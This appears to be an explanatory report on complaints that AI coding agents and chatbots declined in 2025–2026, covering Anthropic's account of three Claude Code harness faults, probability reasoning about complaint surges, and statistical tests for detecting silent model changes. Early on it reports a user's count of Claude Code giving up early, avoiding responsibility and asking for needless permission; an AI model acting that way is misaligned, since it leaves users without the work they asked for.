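In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes on complicated work. This time the argument became public before the company had any findings to publish. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described it in *Fortune* on 14 April. Many people suspected that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had weakened the product to cope, which the company's recent outages and tighter limits at busy hours made plausible. A spokesperson said that Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve demand.

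The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She published an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command). She found that from late February into early March, Claude Code stopped reading several files before it changed anything and began to edit straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* also reports her count of the times Claude Code gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission, which rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. She linked the change to a fall in how much the model reasoned before acting, and pointed to a February update that had hidden its reasoning from users.

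Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered her online under the name bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change", meaning that it changed what users saw but didn't affect the reasoning itself. Since the program no longer saved the reasoning in the files on her computer, an analysis of those files would find less of it whether or not the model was reasoning less. Cherny also said that in early March Anthropic had lowered the default "effort", which sets how much the model reasons. He said that users had complained that Claude used too many tokens, and that a message in the program had announced the change. Many users said they had never noticed it.

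Cherny's point about the files was good, but it answered only part of the complaint. The number of files Claude Code read before an edit does not depend on whether its reasoning is visible. Laurenzo's evidence that its behaviour had changed was better than her evidence for her explanation of why.

On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around an AI model through which users reach it. The model itself had not changed, and customers who used it directly through the API were unaffected.

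The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged this worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. On 7 April it restored the high default and called the lower one "the wrong tradeoff".

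The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that at each step the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, and drops them from the cache after a period without activity. On 26 March it tried to cut the cost of resuming a session that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of the bug, the program deleted it again at every later step and kept only the latest piece. As Claude lost more of the record of its reasons, it repeated itself, seemed to forget things and chose odd tools.

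The bug also stopped requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why other users complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. Those reports probably had the same cause as the reports of forgetfulness, though they seemed to be a separate complaint about money.

The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its answers, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers withdrew the limit on 20 April.

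Anthropic had begun investigating the reports in early March, but at first neither its employees' own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Many employees used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to find. One was an internal experiment with how the system queued messages, and the other was a new way of displaying the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The faulty code had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Finding the cause took more than a week.

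Anthropic called a session left idle for an hour a "corner case", but the developer Simon Willison estimated that he does more of his work in such sessions than in fresh ones. In his post, also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), he counted eleven of them open as he wrote. Engineers who start a new session for every test would hardly ever see a fault that he would run into every day. He concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

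Because the three faults overlapped, no single explanation would have satisfied everybody. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". The lower default effort could not have caused his problem, but the discarded reasoning might have.

Part of the dispute is unresolved. In his reply to Laurenzo, Cherny quoted her estimate that the depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. He pointed instead to Opus 4.6, released early that month, which automatically adjusts how much it reasons. The estimate may be wrong because of the hidden reasoning, or the new model may have reasoned less and Anthropic may not count that as a fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports two further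 claims from Reddit that Anthropic's account doesn't cover. One user said the length limit was still in the instructions after Anthropic announced its removal, and others said Claude Code often hands work to a cheaper model without making it obvious.

### How far outsiders could check

Complaints have continued since then. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collects Reddit posts from late August about five companies' products but does not determine whether the products had got worse. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* on its status page. The opening notice gave no cause, and "performance" on such a page may mean errors or delays as easily as worse answers.

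Apart from those of GPT-4 and the January fault in Codex, these accounts come mainly from the companies whose products were at fault. Nobody else can confirm that the routing error reached 16% of requests, or that OpenAI's older hardware was only slightly worse. Both companies would rather customers blamed accidents that have since been fixed than deliberate cost-cutting. But they also published embarrassing details, including Anthropic's admission that it had knowingly traded away some quality. The accounts are most trustworthy about the faults they admit and least trustworthy about whether anything else was wrong, as the Codex investigation showed within ten weeks.

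Outsiders could check the companies only where they had evidence to examine. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had dated snapshots of GPT-4, and Laurenzo had log files that Claude Code saves on its users' computers. The developer who found the Codex fault could trace the security routine to the change that introduced it, because OpenAI publishes the program's code. Outsiders had no such evidence from the servers on which Anthropic runs Claude, so in 2025 users could describe what was happening but could not find out why.

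### What made some complaints useful

The table puts the faults with known dates in order and sets beside each one what a user could have noticed.

| Fault | Began | First fix | Days | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers, repeatedly for some people and never for others |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text |
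| Codex: deleted settings | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 100 | Some programs ten or more times slower |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Less thorough work |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition after a break |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Shorter answers and slightly worse code |

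The complaint "Claude has got worse" was true on many of these dates, but it helped nobody to find a fault because it fits every row of the table and would also fit a user whose standards had risen. A report of Thai characters in an English sentence is more useful, because a change in the user's expectations could not explain it. OpenAI could likewise link reports of Codex switching languages to a bug it had already found, although the bug affected fewer than one session in 400. Specific symptoms like these are also easy to search for afterwards, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its pre-release checks.

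A vaguer symptom could still help if engineers could examine the session in which it occurred. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted reproducible examples with helping it find the faults of 2026. In 2025 it acted on user reports about an older model, Claude Opus 3, because they were consistent with a token-selection bug it had just found in another model. A single report would have been weak evidence, but engineers could compare the reports with a cause they already suspected.

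The Codex report of January 2026 gave the strongest evidence, because it included a test that anyone could run in a minute and measurements with and without the suspected cause. OpenAI did not have to decide whether the developer's standards had changed or whether the complaint was typical. It fixed the fault in a day, after affected users had been saying for three months that Codex felt slow.

Users were much better at describing symptoms than at explaining them. People who blamed a shortage of computing power in 2025 had often noticed a real fault, and so had Laurenzo, whether or not the claim about hidden reasoning was right. A company that dismisses users' reports because their explanations are wrong will miss real declines.

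## How much a wave of complaints proves

Complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 led to the discovery of three real faults, but the windshield damage people reported in Seattle was ordinary wear. Anyone who receives a new wave of complaints has to decide what to do before knowing whether anything has gone wrong, and a rough calculation can help.

### From a surge to a probability

Suppose an AI product has a serious fault in 5% of months. Complaints surge in 90% of the months with a fault and in 30% of the months without one, because of news stories, rising standards or chance. These numbers are made up for illustration. Over 1,000 months, they give the following counts.

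| | Complaints surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty months | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound months | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 surges, 45 come from a real fault, so the chance of a fault after a surge is about 14%. This is easily confused with the chance of a surge given a fault, which is 90%. Most surges come from sound months because faults are rare.

Working with odds gives the same answer. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Surges are three times as common in faulty months as in sound ones, so a surge multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 19, or a 14% chance. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong a piece of evidence is.

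If complaints surged equally often in faulty and sound months, the likelihood ratio would be one and the chance of a fault would stay at 5%. Research on illusions of decline can therefore show, at most, that complaints are no evidence of a fault. It cannot make a fault less likely than it was before anyone complained. A manager who hears that people always think things are getting worse would be wrong to conclude from this that the product must be fine.

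### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose that a missed fault costs twenty times as much as an investigation. The expected cost of ignoring a surge of complaints is the cost of a missed fault multiplied by the chance that there is one, so investigating is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1 in 20, or 5%. At 14%, the surge is probably a false alarm, but it is still worth investigating because the expected cost of ignoring it is nearly three times the cost of an investigation.

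This assumes that an investigation always finds the fault. If it finds only half of them, the threshold doubles to 10%, and if it finds fewer than about 37%, a surge of this strength no longer justifies the expense. Investigations can miss faults. In October 2025, OpenAI's engineers spent a week on complaints about Codex and failed to find the deleted settings. A check that works as well as a full investigation for a tenth of the cost is worth running when the chance of a fault is above 0.5%. In a month without a surge, that chance is 5 in 670, or 0.7%, so such a check is justified even then.

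The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. The company pays for the investigation, but its customers bear much of the harm from a missed fault. A company that counts only its own losses might treat a missed fault as five times as bad as an investigation, instead of twenty times. Its threshold would then be 20%, and it would ignore a surge that its customers would reasonably want investigated.

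### What adds weight to a surge

The example used only the surge in complaints. In practice, other information is usually available and can change the result a great deal, as the table shows, again with made-up numbers.

| What has happened | Chance of a fault beforehand | How often this happens in faulty months | How often in sound months | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints surge | 5% | 90% | 30% | 14% |
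| Complaints surge after wide news coverage | 5% | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| Complaints surge after a change that users could not see | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Complaints surge after a change that users could see | 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Several unconnected users report the same odd symptom | 5% | 40% | 2% | 51% |

A fault is more likely after a recent change, even before anyone complains. All the faults in Claude and Codex with known start dates began when engineers changed something. But users who know about a change also look for its effects, and some will think they see them even if there are none. New Zealand's thyroxine tablets went from yellow to white, so every patient could see that something was different. Reports from the Israeli health professionals who saw adverse events without knowing about the new formula are therefore better evidence.

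Similarly, complaints made after publicity are weaker evidence. The New Zealand tablet drew few reports before the news stories and many after them, and each early report carries more weight than a later one.

A second surge on another forum would triple the odds again and bring the chance to 32%, but only if the people there had noticed the problem for themselves. If they had read about it on the first forum, the chance would stay at 14%. An outsider can't easily tell which happened, because complaints spread quickly and news outlets quote them.

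The most valuable complaints describe specific symptoms, such as the Thai characters in Claude's answers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a user reported that GPT-5.5 repeated sections and duplicated pages in long documents. The user had worked with the model since its launch and said the problem had started that week. Rising standards can't explain duplicated pages, and engineers can compare the starting date with their list of recent changes. But this is one person's account, and that person's documents may have become longer or harder.

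A long list of symptoms may point to several faults. *A Serious Wake-Up Call Before I/O*, a post on Google's developer forum about its AI model Gemini, describes endless reasoning loops, final sentences hidden behind the input box, and tasks that fail when the user locks the phone. If the post is right, the loops probably come from the model, the hidden sentences from the web page, and the failed tasks from the mobile app. Only the loops would show up in a test of the model.

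The absence of specific symptoms proves much less than their presence. In the last row of the table, 60% of faulty months produce none. Anthropic's lower effort setting in March 2026 made Claude Code's work less thorough, but a user whose standards had risen might also complain that the work was less thorough.

People also complain about chatbots steadily, and any surge has to stand out against that background. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to sort users' reported problems into seven categories from an American government framework. Failures of validity and reliability, such as wrong answers, were the most common. Because the researchers gathered top-ranking posts, their counts do not show how often users meet these problems,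 only that anyone who searches for complaints about a chatbot's answers will find some in any month.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were complaining about its quality within about a week of its release in early September. A new model is a change everybody can see, so the fourth row of the table is the nearest match. Faults and disappointed expectations are both more likely than usual at a launch.

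According to Sina's short Chinese news item *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), the head of the Codex product, known as Tibo, said on 12 September that his team had worked with some of the users and found several faults. Some "skills", which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task, had been written for earlier models, and with Astra they switched on too often or stopped the model from checking its work. An optional experiment in how the software manages the conversation, which had included roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or answer an old message. A few misconfigured servers gave measurably worse answers to the small share of requests that reached them.

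So at least some of the complaints were correct. How many is unknown, because the news item does not give the number of people who complained or the share of them affected by the faults. The experiment cannot explain complaints from people who were not in it. The old skills complicate the question, because a user who kept the same instructions could get worse results even if the model was better than its predecessor. The remaining complaints may come from faults nobody has found, from harder tasks, or from higher expectations of a new flagship model.

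### The Gemini poll of October 2026

The evidence about Gemini is weaker. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a November 2026 poll that asked readers of the technology site Android Authority whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were for yes, just under 20% were for no, 14.6% were for unsure and 5.6% were from people who did not use Gemini. Among voters who used it, nearly two in three saw a decline.

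People chose whether to vote in the poll, so unhappy users may be overrepresented. Suppose that only a quarter of the site's Gemini users think it has got worse, but that they are six times as likely to vote as the others. The poll would then show two thirds seeing a decline, because the 25 unhappy users in every 100 would count as 150 against the other 75. Nobody knows the real ratio. An earlier poll on the same site, about Gemini replacing the older Google Assistant on phones, is weak evidence that the keenest voters are the unhappiest. After the first 909 votes, 46% called the change a downgrade and 10% an improvement. In what appears to be the final count, reported by the Czech news site Volný, the figures were 42% and 13%.

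Readers had also seen complaints about Gemini before they voted. *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), the article that carried the poll, calls Gemini's performance as a phone and car assistant "horrendous" and then quotes several Reddit users who say it has declined. The poll, at the end of the article, had no option for people who thought Gemini had improved. Walker interprets the unsure votes as meaning that those readers saw no perceptible change, but they may not have known whether Gemini had changed.

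The same readers had already criticised Google in June 2026, when Android Authority asked more than 6,000 of them how their experience of Google's products had changed since 2023 and the largest share said it had got worse. That suggests they would vote "worse" in large numbers on almost any question about Google. Yet in another poll that month, Android Authority (2026) found that 71.5% of over 2,000 votes preferred Gemini to ChatGPT. The results are compatible, because a person can prefer a product that is declining. But the preference is only relative to ChatGPT, and a sharp fall in that preference, if the site asked the same question again, would be more informative than the October poll.

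The news coverage makes the case look stronger than it is, because much of it goes back to one set of complaints. Reddit users complained, Android Authority quoted them and opened a poll, a second article reported the votes and quoted new comments, and Volný reported on the second article. Volný does note that the poll is not representative and that there is no evidence for the theory that Google is saving computing power.

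The best reason to take the complaints seriously is a change Google had announced. In October, free users lost access to the newer models, and subscribers to the $4.99-a-month plan lost the stronger Pro models (Walker, 2026, *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*). The change took effect five days before the poll opened. Those users could be getting worse answers from a product with the same name even if no model had got worse. Google had also introduced low, medium and high settings for how much the model reasons, and one of the Reddit users dated the decline to that update.

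These changes do not explain every complaint, because some subscribers to the more expensive plans, who kept their access, also complained. Volný notes that Gemini may choose a model automatically based on a request's difficulty, and that paying users who reach certain limits can continue only on the weaker Flash-Lite. A subscriber could therefore get worse answers late on a busy day without knowing why. Other complaints date back to June, and one reader thought Gemini had last been good in December 2025. Some voters may have been thinking of the phone assistant. Walker (2026) reports in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* that Google had shut down the old assistant in September and that only 13% of voters thought Gemini was an improvement.

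The poll had no questions about which plan people were on, which model they used or when the trouble began. The answers might have separated users who had lost access to a model from the rest. A majority for "worse" was likely whether or not Gemini's models had changed, so the result is very weak evidence that they had.

### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

The calculation leaves out how investigating every surge affects the people who do it. In the example, 285 of the 330 surges (86%) are false alarms, and people who answer alarms that are usually false may stop taking them seriously. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hospital staff call it alarm fatigue when it happens with the monitors that track patients' heartbeat and breathing.

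The proportion of false alarms can be just as high in intensive care. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

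Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital to see whether alarms that needed no action slowed their responses. Of the alarms about patients, 99% on the ordinary ward and 87% in intensive care needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The researchers warn that workload could explain part of this, since a nurse with many alarms may also have more to do.

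False alarms may also lead to deaths outside hospitals. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas where many earlier warnings had been false with tornadoes in areas where few had. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Other differences between the areas could have contributed, although the researchers controlled for several.

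The effect does not appear everywhere. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 collision alerts sent to American air traffic controllers, 45% of which were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers ignored more alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored more of the true ones or responded more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the alert came. Controllers can judge the danger from their screens, while an engineer who receives the complaint "Claude has got worse" usually has nothing else to look at.

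A laboratory study by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, suggests a partial remedy. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, presumably because advice that rarely gives a false alarm also misses more frosts. Lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. Giving people the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. A support team could tell its engineers that a surge has about a one in seven chance of reflecting a real problem. Engineers who find nothing would then have less reason to distrust the next message, because they were told this was the likely outcome.

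### Believing everyone and believing no one

Some organisations respond to every surge of complaints in the same way instead of weighing the reports. They either assume a real fault and go back to the previous version, or blame nostalgia and do nothing. To compare the two rules, suppose that going back removes any fault, but that going back needlessly costs five times as much as an investigation, because customers lose the new version's improvements. The other numbers are the same as before.

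| Policy over 1,000 months | Investigations | Needless returns to the old version | Faulty months missed | Total cost, in investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every surge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Believe every surge | 0 | 285 | 5 | 1,525 |
| Investigate every surge | 330 | 0 | 5 | 430 |

Believing everyone is the worst policy here, but that depends on the stakes. If a missed fault were more than about 32 times as bad as an investigation, dismissing everyone would be worse. If going back were hardly worse than investigating, it would make sense to go back first and investigate afterwards.

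Needlessly going back to an older model can mean losing improvements. Developers whose programs ran GPT-4's code directly had good reason to want the March 2023 version back, but they would have lost the June version's better code, which only needed its extra formatting removed. A company that believes every report will also have to believe contradictory ones. In August 2025, for example, some people found Claude broken and others found it fine. The company may also act on poor evidence because it supports the complaints. In April 2026 some users took a fall in a benchmark score as proof that Claude had declined. The researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the two scores came from different sets of tests and differed little where the tests overlapped, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

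Dismissing every complaint mainly delays fixes. The deleted settings in Codex slowed some users' programs for more than three months. Over time, people who expect to be ignored also stop reporting problems. If complaints surged in only 45% of faulty months instead of 90%, about 27 of the 50 faulty months would pass without a surge instead of five. A surge would also be weaker evidence, with a 7% chance of a fault behind it. Customers who leave do not complain at all. One of the Gemini users whom Android Authority quotes already preferred to use a work account with Claude.

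Going back to the old version and doing nothing can both look successful, because most waves of complaint subside, as Seattle's did within three days. A company that went back will think it fixed the problem, and one that did nothing will think there was no problem, so neither finds out how often it was wrong.

### When the answer suits the person giving it

Whoever would have to pay to fix a fault has an incentive to say it is an illusion. They may also be sincere and partly right, which makes the claim harder to assess.

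Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that, during the dispute over Claude Code in April 2026, Anthropic denied that it had lowered the default effort because of a shortage of computing power. Its staff also blamed part of the problem on how the product looked. Thariq Shihipar, of the Claude Code team, said that changes in presentation affect how users perceive performance, according to Techzine. They do, and hiding the reasoning probably made some people think that Claude was reasoning less. But about a week later Anthropic confirmed the three faults.

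The employees need not have lied. They had not found a fault, so they naturally gave an explanation that did not require one. But they would have said much the same thing if nothing had been wrong. If companies respond this way, before they have found any cause, in 95% of sound months and 80% of faulty ones, the response lowers the chance of a fault after a surge in complaints only from 14% to 12%. If the company instead published a test that comes out clean in 90% of sound months and 30% of faulty ones, a clean result would lower the chance to 5%.

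People who report a decline may also have something to gain. A technology site gains readers from a story about a failing product, and customers may gain from a successful complaint, as Claude Code's subscribers did when Anthropic reset their usage limits as compensation. Their statements may still be true, but they would probably have appeared whether or not they were, so their weight depends on the evidence provided with them.

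## Tests that separate a worse product from a harsher judge

When complaints, polls and company statements cannot settle whether a product has declined, someone has to test it, holding either the judges or the product fixed. If the same people judge the old and current versions in one sitting, any difference in their judgments comes from the product. If people judge an unchanged product in March and in September, any difference comes from the judges or their circumstances.

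### Old and new answers side by side

A chatbot's old answers, unlike last year's bread, can be saved and compared directly with new ones. The investigator puts questions that people asked in the past to the current product, and judges pick the better of the old and new answers to each question. Before the judging, the investigator removes dates and other clues to which answer is older, and decides at random which answer goes on the left.

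If the product has not changed, judges will prefer the old answer in about half of the pairs. If they actually prefer it in 60% of pairs, a test with the usual 5% limit on false positives needs about 194 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. This chance is called the test's power.

The old answers have to be a representative sample, but people tend to save the ones they liked. Suppose a user kept the best of every three answers last year and now compares each with one new answer from an unchanged product. Each comparison then involves four answers, three of them from last year. Any of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the old answer wins 75% of the time. An operator can avoid this bias by automatically saving a random share of answers.

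Judges may also recognise the old version by its style, such as frequent headings. Asking them afterwards to guess which answer was older shows whether the test was blind. A side-by-side choice also applies today's taste to both answers. If people have come to prefer short answers, a wordy old version will lose, even if its readers were happy with it at the time.

A choice between two answers does not show whether either is any good, so Chen and colleagues recommend that judges make a forced choice in every comparison and separately judge whether the answers are acceptable. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor who clicked "both are bad" expressed no preference, so the site could learn that both answers were bad or which one the visitor preferred, but not both. An operator who asks both questions and has acceptability verdicts from last year can compare the two patterns.

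| Blind choice now | Share of current answers accepted, compared with last year | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new win equally often | Lower | The product is about the same and people have become harsher |
| Old wins clearly | Lower | The product is worse, and people may have become harsher too |
| New wins clearly | The same or lower | The product is better and people have become harsher |
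| Old wins clearly | The same | The product is worse and people have become more lenient |

### Running the old version again

Often nobody saved the old answers, but the old version still exists, so the operator can run the same saved tasks on both versions. If a computer can check the results, for example by running code that a model has written, the score doesn't depend on anyone's standards. If the results need judgment, people can score both sets blind, or a language model can score them using fixed written instructions. The language model has biases, but it applies the same ones to both versions as long as the model itself doesn't change.

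*RADE*, a framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one. For outcomes that fall into a few types, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person, *RADE* (2026) also proposes a simple measure of change:

*D* = the probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same request

Suppose that both versions answer 900 of 1,000 saved requests and decline 100. The new version may still decline 60 requests that the old one answered and answer 60 that the old one declined, which makes *D* 12%. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so the 120 requests need inspection before anyone calls them failures. *D* also does not count cases where a worse answer replaces a better one, because both are answers. AI models vary from run to run, so the operator should first run the old version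 twice and compare the results. If 9% of outcomes differ even then, most of the 12% is ordinary variation.

The rerun has to go through the same system as the user's request. A test of the model alone would have missed the harness faults in Claude Code in spring 2026. Testing every combination of model and harness shows where a loss comes from. The figures in this made-up example are success rates on the same saved tasks.

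| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 80% | 81% |
| New harness | 71% | 72% |

The new model is one point better than the old one in either harness, but users went from 80% to 72% because the harness changed at the same time.

Companies that build on another company's model have less control, since the supplier can change the model without changing the address they send requests to. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) advises these companies to write down what the model must do, such as return data in a valid format, and to test the riskiest uses, including security and billing, before accepting an update. This catches failures to meet the written requirements but misses the loss of any quality the company didn't write down.

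### Judging something that has not changed

A frozen reference is an item known not to have changed, which people judge alongside the product suspected of getting worse. The operator mixes the reference's answers in with the product's without telling the judges.

Suppose people accepted 83% of a product's answers in March and 76% in September. In the same weeks, they accepted 83% of the reference's answers in March and 78% in September. The reference did not get worse, so its fall of 5 points has another cause, such as harsher judges. If that cause affected the product equally, it accounts for 5 of the product's 7 points:

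(76 − 83) − (78 − 83) = −2

A fall of about 2 points remains unexplained, but it could be due to chance if there were too few judgments. With 1,000 judgments in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for the remaining fall runs from about −3 to +7 points, so it could easily be zero. The interval would just exclude zero with about 6,100 judgments in each group.

The subtraction works only if a change in judges' standards moves the acceptance rates of the reference and the product by the same amount. Stricter judging might lower an excellent reference's acceptance rate from 99% in March to 98% in September but lower an average product's by 5 points. The operator would then wrongly attribute 4 points of the drop to the product. Using several references with acceptance rates close to the product's is safer. On Chatbot Arena, where the references were other unchanged models, this kind of adjustment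 removed most of the apparent decline.

If the reference is an old model answering today's questions, its acceptance rate can fall because the judges are harsher or because the questions are harder. If the reference is a set of saved answers to saved questions, only harsher judges can lower the rate, which is why Chen and colleagues call it the stricter anchor. An operator who has both references can separate the effect of harsher judges from that of harder questions. Suppose that the reference in the example was an old model and that acceptance of saved answers fell from 83% to 80%.

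| What people judged | Fall in acceptance | What could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved answers to saved questions | 3 points | Harsher judges |
| An old model's answers to today's questions | 5 points | Harsher judges and harder questions |
| The product's answers to today's questions | 7 points | Harsher judges, harder questions and a worse product |

By subtraction, 3 points come from the judges, 2 from the questions and 2 from the product, with the same uncertainty as before.

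Judges who see the same reference answer repeatedly will remember their earlier ratings, so the operator should draw from a large pool. Reference answers can also go out of date. An explanation of tax rules that was right last year can be wrong now, so a lower rating for it would not mean that judges had become harsher. Before retiring a reference, the operator should use it alongside its replacement for a while so that the old and new ratings can be linked.

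### Whether a hosted model has changed

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot know whether it is still the one they tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers receive. A provider can also cut costs by quantizing a model, or storing its numbers with less precision, which may make it less capable. Researchers have developed statistical tests that detect such changes without access to the provider's systems.

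*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the same model. The tester collects about ten answers from each source to each of roughly 20 to 25 prompts, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose pairs of answers from the trusted copy match at 30 of 50 positions on average, pairs from the service also match at 30, and mixed pairs match at only 22. The estimated distance between the sources is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22, or 16. If both were running the same model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be near zero. To check whether 16 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and count how often the piles are at least that far apart.

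The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, but it was much weaker against the mildest quantization. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. These differences did not always mean lower quality. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap, and some pairs were far apart because both services failed nearly every task in different ways.

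Later researchers have used the method to test companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's own service. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sampled.

Each test needs hundreds of answers, which is expensive to repeat every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method. Some services return the next token along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely candidates. The researchers sent the prompt "x" and asked for one token of output. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged the values over several requests at each date. They then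 averaged the differences between dates across tokens and used the same kind of shuffling to test whether the result was more than chance.

Nearly any change to a model shifts these probabilities a little, even when the change has nothing to do with the letter "x". The method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14, against $146 for Model Equality Testing. The researchers ran this comparison on their own benchmark of small changes, which favors a very sensitive method, but that is unlikely to explain all of a thousandfold difference in cost. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned probabilities.

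The remaining services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses the few prompts for which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. With its randomness setting at zero, a model picks the likeliest token, so it should give the same first token every time. On these prompts, however, small variations in computation decide between the two tokens, so the first token can vary. Any slight change in the model tends to break the tie. The procedure has three stages.

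1. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers.
2. The tester repeats each of these prompts 50 times to record the usual mix of answers.
3. At every later check, the tester sends five of the prompts three times each. If they have stopped producing a mix, the model has probably changed.

The test needs several prompts because even a tied prompt can give matching answers by chance. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt all match 25% of the time, but this happens on five such prompts at once only about 0.1% of the time. The researchers found at least one usable prompt on 78% of 131 services. In an earlier run, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model twice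 the size.

All these tests can detect that the product has changed, but not whether it got worse. They work well as a signal to rerun the saved tasks. They can miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server at random, a check that sends 15 requests has only an 11% chance of reaching that server.

### Checking every day without constant alarms

A test with a 5% false-positive rate is reasonable for a single question, but if the operator repeats it daily, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is about 79%. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services hourly in 2025 for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 checks. A 5% threshold would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers raised an alarm only when a service's score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and high in absolute terms. This left 37 suspected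 changes, 34 of them in models with openly published parameters, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

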